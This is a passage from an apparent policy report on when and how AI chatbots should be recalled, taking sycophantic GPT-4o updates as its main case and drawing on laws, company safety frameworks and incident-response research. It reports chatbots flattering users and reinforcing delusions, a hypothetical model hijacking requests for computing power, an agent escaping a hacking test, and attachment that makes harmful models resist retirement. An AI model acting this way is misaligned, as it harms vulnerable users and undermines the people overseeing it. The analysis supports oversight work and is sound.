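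The larger obstacle is that the Act covers "any article" made for consumers to use. A talking teddy bear is clearly an article, but a chatbot on a company's servers is much less obviously one, and the CPSC has not established that it has authority over such a chatbot. If FoloToy's Kumma bear had caused concern under this law, the company would have had to consider a report as soon as it learned that the bear explained how to light matches.

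In lawsuits for damages, courts have had to consider whether a chatbot app is a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She was also not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

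Sycophancy is hard to classify under that distinction. "You are right and your doctors are wrong" is an expression, but a reward signal that trains a model to agree with its users looks like a design choice. A plaintiff would do better to challenge the training and the lack of tests for sycophancy than any particular sentence. OpenAI's post-mortem of the GPT-4o update would be useful evidence for this.

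Conway's ruling does not bind other judges. It came before any trial, and the case then settled, so no appeals court will review it. In 2023, two California judges had already disagreed over product liability claims against social media platforms. A state judge rejected those claims but let negligence claims proceed, while a federal judge examined the apps feature by feature and allowed some of the product claims. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would resolve the question for AI systems by classifying them as products.

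The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A family could then sue over a defective chatbot without having to argue that software is a product, but the directive does not require anyone to report or withdraw a defective product.

Even if American law treated a chatbot as a product, the company selling it would not automatically have to recall it. Under the usual rule, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller began one and carried it out carelessly. In California, a jury can also find a company liable if a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled the product. Even where the law does not require a recall, the threat of damages may persuade a company to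 withdraw an update.

### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closer to the facts of the case. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A general-purpose chatbot with memory could well qualify.

An operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring at-risk users to a crisis service. This condition amounts to a duty to withdraw a chatbot that has no protocol. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, has a similar condition.

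The condition in SB 243 depends more on whether a company has a safeguard than on whether the safeguard works. If the hypothetical company had a protocol and the update made the chatbot ignore it, the company could argue that it had maintained one. The families could answer that a protocol that no longer works isn't being maintained. SB 243 lets injured people sue for damages and an injunction, so a judge could order the company to change or withdraw the chatbot. This part of the law would help the 2,000 people with delusions less, because it covers only suicide and self-harm.

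From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report annually how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, but not to report individual incidents. This figure cannot serve as a warning of a bad update, because an update that made the chatbot miss half of all crises would halve the referrals, making it look as if fewer users were in trouble.

### China's duty to stop and correct

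China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, combine duties that Western laws keep separate. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem through measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If a provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

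The Measures also forbid harming other people's physical or mental health, so a regulator could plausibly treat the update as a violation. But the duty to stop and report applies only to "illegal content", and an excessively warm reply to a delusional user may not contain any. The Measures set no numerical threshold, so the authorities have almost complete discretion over when a suspension is justified.

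In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality. The draft required providers to recognise extreme emotions and dependence in users and to intervene. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users also needed a security assessment. These thresholds are based on a service's size rather than the harm it does, and the duty to intervene applies to one conversation at a time. A provider could therefore comply by intervening with each user separately, without withdrawing an update that was endangering them.

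### Thresholds that nobody can test

Gomez and colleagues examined whether criteria like these would catch real incidents. They drew on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance and nuclear safety to build an eight-step procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. The steps include checking whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe it was and whether it crossed borders. They then applied the procedure to ten cases and varied the details to see when the result changed.

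The procedure escalated five cases, including Grok's sexualised images and psychological harm from chatbots. It issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One discarded case concerned claims that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities to a user's violent conversations before the user carried out a school shooting. The procedure excluded it because the AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause.

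The psychological harm case passed only because the procedure groups incidents with a shared cause; each conversation was too mild to count alone. Even after grouping, the harm reached only level 3 of 5 in any one category. Escalation normally requires level 4, so the result depended on a broader judgement about the total harm, which weakens the claim that the procedure "caught" the case. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. With ten cases and no agreed right answers, the exercise is better at exposing gaps in the procedure than at measuring its accuracy.

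Companies can't test in practice whether some legal thresholds have been met. Developers have no scale for judging when harm to a person's health is "serious". To apply the clause on fundamental rights, a company would have to list every relevant EU obligation, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. A regulator could fix part of the problem by borrowing a definition of serious harm, such as the hospital stay that marks a level 3 injury on the EU's product risk scale. But the company would seldom learn that a user had gone to hospital.

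SB 53 has the opposite fault, since its figures are precise but very few incidents could reach them. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report major computer failures. Its thresholds include:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in at least two EU countries;
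- a cost of more than €100,000.

A bank can check all of these, because it knows which customers could not log in and for how long. The figures work poorly for chatbots. In a product with 800 million weekly users, 10% is 80 million people, and a rare psychological harm would never reach that many. The 100,000 figure is too low if a company counts people in distress, since OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 weekly users with possible psychosis or mania would exceed it every week. The 2,004 people in the hypothetical case would fall far below both figures.

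DORA considers more than the number of people affected. An incident in a critical service generally counts as major if it crosses any two thresholds. The sycophantic update would cross two because it lasted over a day and reached several countries, but so would almost any fault in a chatbot that people use across Europe. Rules for AI could usefully follow DORA in combining several measurable quantities and adding up incidents with the same cause, but they would need new thresholds.

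Gomez and colleagues also doubt that separate incidents are the right unit for psychological harm. Among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, some harm is always occurring, so a rule that required a report for any harm would trigger reports constantly, while one that required a distinct event might never trigger any. They propose measuring the normal rate of harm and reporting abnormal rises, as banks do with fraud losses. Regulators would first need common definitions of harm and continuous data from the companies, which now publish only occasional snapshots.

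The same paper shows why the definitions have to come first. It cites roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with signs of "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation" as evidence of continuing harm, but OpenAI's figure covered only psychosis and mania and was an estimate of distress rather than harm.

A limit on abnormal rises would work well for the sycophantic update, because the company could compare how often the chatbot reinforced delusions before and after the release. It would work less well for a product that had been harmful from its first day. If a chatbot had always reinforced delusions in one conversation in 1,000, that rate would be its baseline, and the company would not have to report it.

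## How a model is taken down and brought back

When a company withdraws a model, by choice or by order, its own staff have to do it, often before anyone knows what went wrong. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues adapted a procedure for this from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. At the time, most research on dangerous models was about testing them before release.

### Five kinds of correction

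O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine:

- *Limits on users* block particular people or groups, or shut out everyone who is not on an approved list.
- *Limits on frequency* cap how many prompts people can send, how many users the model has or how many applications can run on it.
- *Limits on capabilities* filter the model's output, reduce how much text it can take into account or restart conversations after a set number of replies.
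- *Limits on use cases* forbid high-stakes applications or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- *Shutdown* ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. It can include a ban on bringing the model back until an independent review approves.

The paper is about catastrophic risks from misuse or from a model's own behaviour, but some of these measures would also help with sycophancy. Restarting long conversations, for example, could interrupt the build-up of flattery, as long as the chatbot's memory did not carry the delusion into the next conversation. An approved list would be less useful, because a company rarely knows in advance which users are vulnerable.

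### Triggers and authority

The procedure has four stages. During preparation, the company decides what would trigger a correction, who can order it and what customers will use instead. During monitoring, staff watch for the triggers and rule out false alarms. During execution, the company contains the harm and then fixes its cause. In the follow-up, it decides whether to restore the model and works out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

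One example trigger from O'Brien and colleagues is "demonstrable evidence" that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting and moves everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of the model until it has fixed the problem. This rule has no numerical threshold, but it specifies the evidence, the action and when the action ends. They also recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high one for a shutdown.

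In another of their scenarios, the company's software automatically suspends most access to a model when users mark 3% of replies as unsatisfactory. The model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power, and about 15% of its replies have nothing to do with what people asked. But people see only about a tenth of the irrelevant replies, because other software handles the rest. If the limit applies to all replies, the figure would reach only 1.5% even if users marked every irrelevant reply they saw. It would reach 3% an hour later, when irrelevant replies had doubled to 30%. Counting only the replies that people see would have triggered the suspension much sooner. Neither way of counting would catch sycophancy, because users tend to rate sycophantic replies highly.

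In the same scenario, the staff on duty conclude by 5 am that a hack has occurred, but they don't yet know that the model is responsible. The chief executive is asleep, and the team leader decides to shut the model down without further permission, partly because the cause is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of authority to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about the April 2025 update had no such authority.

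Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts are all designed with emergency shutdowns, but a business that has built its software on a chatbot may not have planned for the chatbot to suddenly become unavailable.

### What company frameworks promise

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an AI evaluation organisation, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them. Many of these conditions apply before release. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model whose dangerous capabilities it cannot control. Microsoft's and G42's promises could also cover a model already in use. Microsoft will "pause" deployment over a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and G42 will restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary safeguards, but neither passage sets a deadline.

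xAI had actual numbers. To deploy a model, it required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The second limit shows that a precise threshold can still be a lenient one.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had the clearest withdrawal clause. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model in one subject area. If those were inadequate, it would "de-deploy" the model, replace it with a less capable one, and restore the original once the safeguards met the required standard.

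Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no such clause. Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. Its firmer promises to delay apply only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises that a company won't honour, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

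Anthropic's argument is stronger for pausing development of new models than for withdrawing a faulty update, because going back to last month's version for a week would barely affect a company's competitive position. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a compliance framework separate from the policy covers the company's response to safety incidents. The company must also publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its public models justify their risks.

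OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the deployment of models with "High" capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised their risks. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An OpenAI statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also describes incident plans with "escalation thresholds", but does not give the thresholds.

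These frameworks deal mainly with weapons, hacking and loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also covers manipulation, but focuses on people misusing a model to cause large-scale harm. If an update accidentally made a model flatter thousands of users into delusions, probably none of the clauses described here would trigger a withdrawal.

### Fast fixes and complete ones

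The fastest fix is often incomplete, and the most complete one is the most disruptive.

| Measure | How long it took in a documented case | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours, for the sycophantic GPT-4o update | The tendency in the model's weights |
| Rollback | About 24 hours, for the same update | Any fault that the older version shares |
| New safety classifier | Under three weeks, including talks with the government, for Fable 5 | The abilities behind the filter, and new ways around it |
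| Full shutdown | Under five hours, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The needs of everyone who relied on the model |

Suppose a fault harms ten people an hour. If a rollback takes effect after 24 hours, 240 people are harmed. If the company also changes the system prompt after two hours and this halves the harm, the total falls to 130. If it instead shuts the model down after five hours, the total is 50. The shutdown is therefore better than the prompt change and rollback only if losing the model harms fewer than 80 other people. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own before an emergency.

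This calculation doesn't work when a single bad output could be catastrophic. In another scenario, O'Brien and colleagues imagine attackers getting instructions for airborne rabies from a model. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but realises that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it cuts off access for everyone.

Quick fixes can also hide a fault. If a new prompt makes a model's flattery less obvious, users will probably complain less, which would reduce the pressure on the company to retrain the model. The company should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and continue testing it without the new prompt.

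### Fallbacks and business customers

A fallback can be an older model, ordinary software or a person. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance, write them into contracts and contact those customers first in an emergency. By contrast, the National Eating Disorders Association was closing its staffed helpline, which could have served as a fallback, just as it had to withdraw the chatbot it was promoting as a replacement.

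An older model is a safe fallback only if it lacks the same fault. In the scenario about hijacked requests, the company will not bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour. OpenAI published no such check when it went back to its late-March version of GPT-4o, which Sam Altman had already described as too sycophantic.

Contracts can also create pressure to restore a model too early. If a developer guarantees that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for less than nine hours a year. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies. They also suggest deciding on refunds beforehand, so that the cost doesn't discourage a necessary withdrawal.

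Companies often give business customers more time to leave an old model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period when organisations can keep using some older models. This is sensible when a company retires a model because it is outdated. But if the model is dangerous, the withdrawal has to cover every version that customers can still reach, including those built into other companies' products.

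### When copies are out of reach

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their procedure because a developer can't enforce these restrictions on copies that other people control. Stolen weights pose the same problem. The developer can still monitor for incidents and warn people, but it can no longer shut those copies down itself.

Most large AI services run in cloud companies' data centres, so these companies could cut off a customer running a dangerous open model, which the model's developer can't do. They would need to know which model the customer was running, and finding out could require intrusive monitoring. They also couldn't disable a copy on someone's own computer.

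How much it matters that private copies stay in use after a model is withdrawn depends on the danger. One private copy may be enough for someone trying to design a weapon. A sycophantic companion does most of its damage through services with many users, which are easier for cloud companies, app stores and regulators to find. Withdrawing those services could still prevent most of the harm, even with private copies in use.

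### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI's attempt to replace GPT-4o shows how much users can lose when a model is withdrawn. On 6–7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that protests under the hashtag #Keep4o began within hours. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026), and it did so.

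OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its warmth. It said that by January newer models had better personalities and more ways to customise them, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in the announcement.

The 0.1% figure probably understates demand. Only paying subscribers had got the model back, so if OpenAI counted all users, most of them could not have chosen it. If 5% of users were subscribers, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even 0.1% of all users would probably be hundreds of thousands of people.

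GPT-4o also remained available to developers through the API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of it. This was a reasonable compromise for ending a product line, but it would have left a large gap in a safety recall.

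### Grief, and whether it is a reason to keep a model

Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people wrote that they were grieving. One had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business.

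Many people were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Among the 31 posts with the most words about coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Lai treats this finding as suggestive because the group is small. The finding still gives companies a reason to announce retirements in advance, as OpenAI did in January, and to offer a transition.

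The posts are good evidence that some users suffered, but we can't tell from them how many did or how badly, because they came from only 381 accounts and people may exaggerate when they campaign in public. Speakers of other languages were distressed too, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning". Lai also cites earlier research in which users of the companion app Replika compared the removal of erotic role-play in 2023 to their companion's death.

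Others see this attachment as a danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the most harmful companion model could also be the hardest to withdraw, and protests would be a poor guide to whether a company should keep it.

Users' attachment to a model is too weak a reason to withdraw it, because people also become attached to things that help them. The reason is much stronger when users also stop sleeping, give up treatment or lose touch with their friends. For GPT-4o, there was separate evidence of danger. It scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as the standard GPT-5 model on OpenAI's own test, and Transluce later found that it reinforced delusions or mania in more than two-thirds of simulated conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI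 is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes a "people-pleasing" style that some users had grown attached to. OpenAI therefore restored the model to some of the people most likely to be affected by its main fault, sycophancy.

Users' distress matters more to how a company withdraws a model than to whether it should. Delay also adds to the distress if new users keep becoming attached. When the danger is gradual, the company can close the model to new users first, then give existing users notice, a way to save their conversations and help with moving to another model. Lai recommends similar "end-of-life" arrangements. When the danger is immediate, the company may have to skip the notice, but it can still help users move to another model.

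### What a return should require

A company may have to take a model down on suspicion, but it should have stronger evidence before bringing it back. O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can fail catastrophically. They want extensive testing, ideally by outsiders, and if no reliable fix exists, they suggest alternatives such as decommissioning. They don't specify which tests a model must pass. Four requirements would cover most cases.

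1. *A confirmed cause.* The company should reproduce the failure, undo the suspected change and check that the failure disappears. This is easiest when the cause lies in the software around the model. National Law Review's *AI Governance Series Part 1* reports that specific system changes could explain a Grok failure in 2025 that led to a temporary shutdown. A fault in the weights may require retraining the model several times.
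2. *A fix tested on the original failure.* Testers should repeat the conversations that went wrong, along with variations that the company did not use while developing the fix.
3. *A check for new failures.* A model trained to flatter less may become cold or refuse too much. In its January announcement, OpenAI said it was still working on "overly cautious or preachy responses" in ChatGPT.
4. *Monitoring afterwards.* The company can return the model to a small share of users first, with a stated failure rate at which it will withdraw it again.

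The documented returns meet these requirements unevenly.

| Return | Confirmed cause | Fix tested on the original failure | Check for new failures | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT after the April 2025 rollback | No, only a likely explanation | No published result | Some care over stability, but no published safety check | Better evaluations promised |
| Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia, early 2026 | Yes, an image feature without adequate safeguards | No published result | No published result | Indonesia warned that it could block Grok again |
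| Fable 5, July 2026 | Yes, a known jailbreak | Yes, with over 99% of attempts blocked | Partly, since Anthropic reported more false alarms but no rate | Anthropic promised to detect and report misuse |

Fable 5 came closest, and it is the only one of the three with a published success rate for its fix. Its fault was also the easiest to test, because Anthropic could repeat a known technique and count how often it worked. The ChatGPT rollback needed less new testing in one respect, since the restored version had already been in use for weeks. But OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress during those weeks, so the lack of a known disaster was weak evidence that the older version was safe.

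GPT-4o's return in August 2025 met none of the four requirements. OpenAI had removed the model to make way for a new product, so it may not have thought of the return as a safety decision. But it had just measured GPT-4o as more sycophantic than its replacement, and the reasons it gave for bringing the model back were about what users wanted. A company that applies return tests only after an official safety withdrawal can bring back a model with a known fault without testing it.

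## How a recall criterion could be written and published

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general from American states, territories and Washington, D.C., wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter and mislead their users. Their 16 demands included recalls. The letter is a good starting point for a recall criterion because it names the behaviour and the remedy, but a company could not tell from it when to act.

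### What the attorneys general asked for

The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories want a company to recall a generative AI product "if you cannot stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs". They also want companies to:

- log incidents and corrective measures publicly;
- publish response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs;
- sort complaints about sycophancy into categories and publish summary statistics;
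- directly notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful outputs;
- commit to releasing safety test results, including those for sycophancy, before each rollout.

The letter doesn't specify how many harmful outputs should trigger a recall, and "cannot stem" is ambiguous. Suppose a company cuts dangerous outputs from 5,000 a week to 500 but can't reduce them further. It could argue that it has stemmed them, and an official could answer that 500 a week are still getting through. The letter also sets no deadline, so a company that keeps working on fixes never has to concede that it cannot stem the outputs.

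The definition of "delusional" is far too broad for a recall rule. It covers any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and any output in which the chatbot presents itself as human. A wrong date for a battle would count. If 500 million people each asked one question a week and 1% of the answers contained a mistake, the chatbot would produce five million "delusional" outputs a week, very few of them related to delusions. The word "dangerous" narrows the recall clause, but the signatories don't define it.

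The 24-hour test in the example needs a starting point. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it changed the system prompt on the day it decided that the model was misbehaving, more than three days after the rollout began. It would pass the test if the 24 hours ran from that decision, but fail if they ran from the start of the rollout.

For the recall procedure, the signatories point to the *Recall Checklist* from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The checklist is for companies that already know they have to recall a product, so it does not help them decide whether a recall is due. Its steps include stopping production, identifying the affected models, isolating the stock, warning distributors and choosing a remedy. Some steps suit chatbots well, such as giving the corrected product a new model number and keeping the notice on the company's website indefinitely,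 but others do not, such as planning how to ship returns.

The agency's guidance on that decision is in CPSC's *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021), which the letter does not cite. It sorts hazards into three classes by severity and likelihood:

- *Class A:* death or grievous injury is likely, or serious injury is very likely.
- *Class B:* death or grievous injury is possible but not likely, serious injury is likely, or moderate injury is very likely.
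- *Class C:* serious injury is possible but not likely, or moderate injury is possible.

All three classes call for corrective action, and the class guides how fast and how widely the company must act. Neither the handbook nor the FDA's recall regulations give figures for these likelihoods.

Vagueness has some advantages in an opening letter, because the signatories enforce different state laws and a numerical threshold might have encouraged companies to stay just below it. But companies can't prepare for a recall, and the public can't tell whether one is overdue, until someone specifies what would trigger it.

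### Replies and lawsuits

The signatories asked for commitments by 16 January 2026 and for meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). In the responses reported by California Insider, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI committed to a recall procedure. Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI said that it was reviewing the letter, shared the concerns and was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress.

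In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the subpoena covers documents on "model sycophancy", user engagement and retention. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had protections in place, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). Florida, which had signed the December letter, sued the company in June.

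Eight more states, five of which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer-protection law. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and gave them dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

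A settlement with OpenAI could contain a precise recall criterion, but it would not apply to other companies' chatbots. Levy notes that the new child-safety measures Meta agreed to in an $18 billion settlement in August did not bind its competitors.

### The parts of a criterion

A usable criterion specifies the behaviour, how the company measures it, the baseline, the severity grade, the level that triggers action, the deadline, who decides and the condition for the product's return. A company can exploit the omission of any of these.

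The criterion should describe a behaviour that a reviewer can recognise in a transcript. "Sycophancy" is too vague, but two reviewers will usually agree on whether a chatbot told a man who hears voices that the voices are real. The criterion should also apply before anyone is injured. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, if severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and if nobody can see both the danger and its result. A chatbot that tells a suicidal user how to kill themselves meets all three conditions. It meets the third because the company holds the transcript but seldom learns of a death.

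A recall criterion needs a unit for counting failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures, and harm spread across many people, as unsolved problems. If a chatbot affirms one woman's delusion 300 times in a month, a company could report 300 failures or one. Counting each affected user once a week is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps one long conversation from dominating the figures but still shows that the failure continued.

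The company should also count failures that outsiders report. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Psychological harm is different because the person affected may not realise that anything is wrong, so the figure supports only a general caution against relying on scans.

Comparing every new version with a fixed reference version prevents small declines from compounding across updates. Companies naturally compare a new version with the last one, but if each update may be 20% worse than its predecessor, ten updates can make the product about six times worse (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2) without breaking the rule.

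Severity grades should account for who is at risk. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but that existing severity scales don't adjust for the people affected.

The level should be set before release. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that firms whose services depend on AI define in advance "how bad is too bad" and treat a model as failed once its answers are bad enough, even if it is still running. The deadline should start at the first credible sign of trouble, because if it starts when the company confirms the problem, a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

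Somebody must have the authority to act. CPSC recommends giving an official or team full authority to start a recall, with the chief executive's backing. The attorneys general likewise want named executives, and they want companies to keep revenue optimisation out of safety decisions. It would be sensible to make withdrawing a model easier than restoring it, so that one safety officer can roll it back at night but only a panel can restore it.

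The condition for return needs a test that the company can pass or fail. After an agent escaped from one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues asked the company in August 2026 to stop certain tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them "in a controlled and responsible way". OpenAI and the states could disagree indefinitely about whether OpenAI had met that condition.

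### One failure rate, two products

The form of the rule matters a great deal, as an example with invented figures shows. A general chatbot has 500 million weekly users and a companion app has one million. Each has one serious failure per 100,000 weekly users, so the chatbot has 5,000 a week and the app has 10. Only 1% of the chatbot's failures are life-threatening (50 a week), compared with 40% of the app's (four a week), because the app attracts isolated people in crisis.

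The weighted rule in the table gives 100 points to a life-threatening failure and one point to any other serious failure. The chatbot scores 4,950 + 50 × 100 = 9,950, or about 2 points per 100,000 users. The app scores 6 + 4 × 100 = 406, or about 41 points per 100,000 users.

| Rule | Level for withdrawal | Chatbot, 500 million users | App, one million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only | 100 serious failures a week | Withdraw (5,000) | Keep (10) |
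| Rate only | 1.5 serious failures per 100,000 users | Keep (1) | Keep (1) |
| Severity-weighted rate | 10 points per 100,000 users | Keep (2) | Withdraw (41) |

The count-only rule reflects the total number of people in danger, but it is biased against large products. The app could stay in use with 99 failures a week, even though its failure rate would be nearly ten times the chatbot's. The chatbot's owner could avoid the rule by splitting the product into 51 brands with about 98 failures each.

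This rule also exposes the largest products to false alarms. If an automated scan wrongly flags one user in a million, the chatbot gets 500 false flags a week, five times the limit, even if it has no real failures. Acting on them would interrupt service for 500 million people. The app never reaches the limit, so its 520 failures a year never trigger action.

A count of failures is a good trigger for investigation and repair, but a rate is a better trigger for withdrawal. A large product usually helps more people as well as harming more, so withdrawing it takes away more benefit. If the harm and the lost benefit both grow in proportion to the number of users, size makes no difference to whether withdrawal is worthwhile. Size does matter for investigation and repair, because investigating a fault or retraining a model takes about the same amount of work whether it prevents ten failures or 5,000.

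The rate-only rule treats both products alike, but chance affects the app's failure rate much more than the chatbot's. If failures are independent, the chatbot's weekly total will typically vary by about 1.4% (√5,000 ≈ 71), so it will practically never reach its limit of 7,500 by chance. The app reaches its limit at 15 failures instead of its usual 10, which will happen by chance in about 8% of weeks, or roughly four false alarms a year.

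Engineers have standard ways to reduce false alarms. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a framework for replacing models whose data change over time. The framework rolls back a new model only if its accuracy is more than a set margin below the old model's. If the data may be corrupted, it requires several bad assessments in a row before acting. If the app had to exceed its limit two weeks in a row to trigger the criterion, a false alarm would occur about once every three years.

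However, failures continue during the confirmation period. If an update doubles the failure rate, a second week of confirmation means 10 extra failures for the app and 5,000 for the chatbot. The extra week adds almost no certainty for the chatbot, because it normally has about 700 failures a day and a single day's data would already be convincing. Larger products should therefore have shorter confirmation periods.

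Of the three rules, only the severity-weighted one flags the app, but its result depends on the weights. If a life-threatening failure were worth 10 points instead of 100, the app would score 4.6 per 100,000 and stay in use. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting different harms on one scale involves value judgements. Publishing those judgements is better than leaving them to whoever is on duty.

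The weighted rule also causes false alarms for small products. With a million users, a single life-threatening failure crosses the limit. A second app of the same size that was as safe as the chatbot, with one life-threatening failure every ten weeks on average, would cross the limit in about one week in ten. No choice of time window avoids both false alarms and delays. Adding up points over 12 weeks, with a limit of 1,200, would almost eliminate these false alarms, but the dangerous app would then take three weeks to reach the limit, with about 12 life-threatening failures in the meantime.

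A practical criterion could combine the three rules and attach a different action to each. The figures below are again only an illustration.

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | To a user who shows signs of a crisis, the model affirms a delusion, discourages treatment or encourages self-harm |
| Measurement | The company scans conversations, has trained reviewers check a sample and adds outside reports; each affected user counts once a week |
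| Baseline | A fixed reference version, with a published failure rate |
| Severity grade | Two reviewers grade each checked failure as life-threatening (100 points) or otherwise serious (one point), without waiting for proof of injury |
| Level | Investigate and repair at 100 serious failures a week; roll back at 1.5 times the reference rate; suspend at 10 points per 100,000 users, over 12 weeks for small products |
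| Deadline | Start a partial fix within 24 hours of the first credible sign, and finish a rollback within 48 |
| Who decides | A named safety officer, whom product managers cannot overrule |
| Condition for return | Outside testers find a failure rate no higher than the reference version's, and the company restores the model to 1% of users first |

This wording also makes "cannot stem" testable. For example, if the rate is still above the limit 14 days after the first fix, the company has not stemmed the outputs and must recall every version with the same fault.

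### Objections to a published threshold

Companies can game a published number. They might train a model on the conversations used to test it, so that the score improves more than the behaviour does. They might also count people who merely opened the app as users, which could raise the weekly total from 500 million to 600 million and cut the failure rate by 17%. The best protection is to publish the definitions and the limit but keep the test conversations secret, replace them regularly and let outsiders check the figures. Keeping the limit secret would be worse, because the company could then change it after seeing the results.

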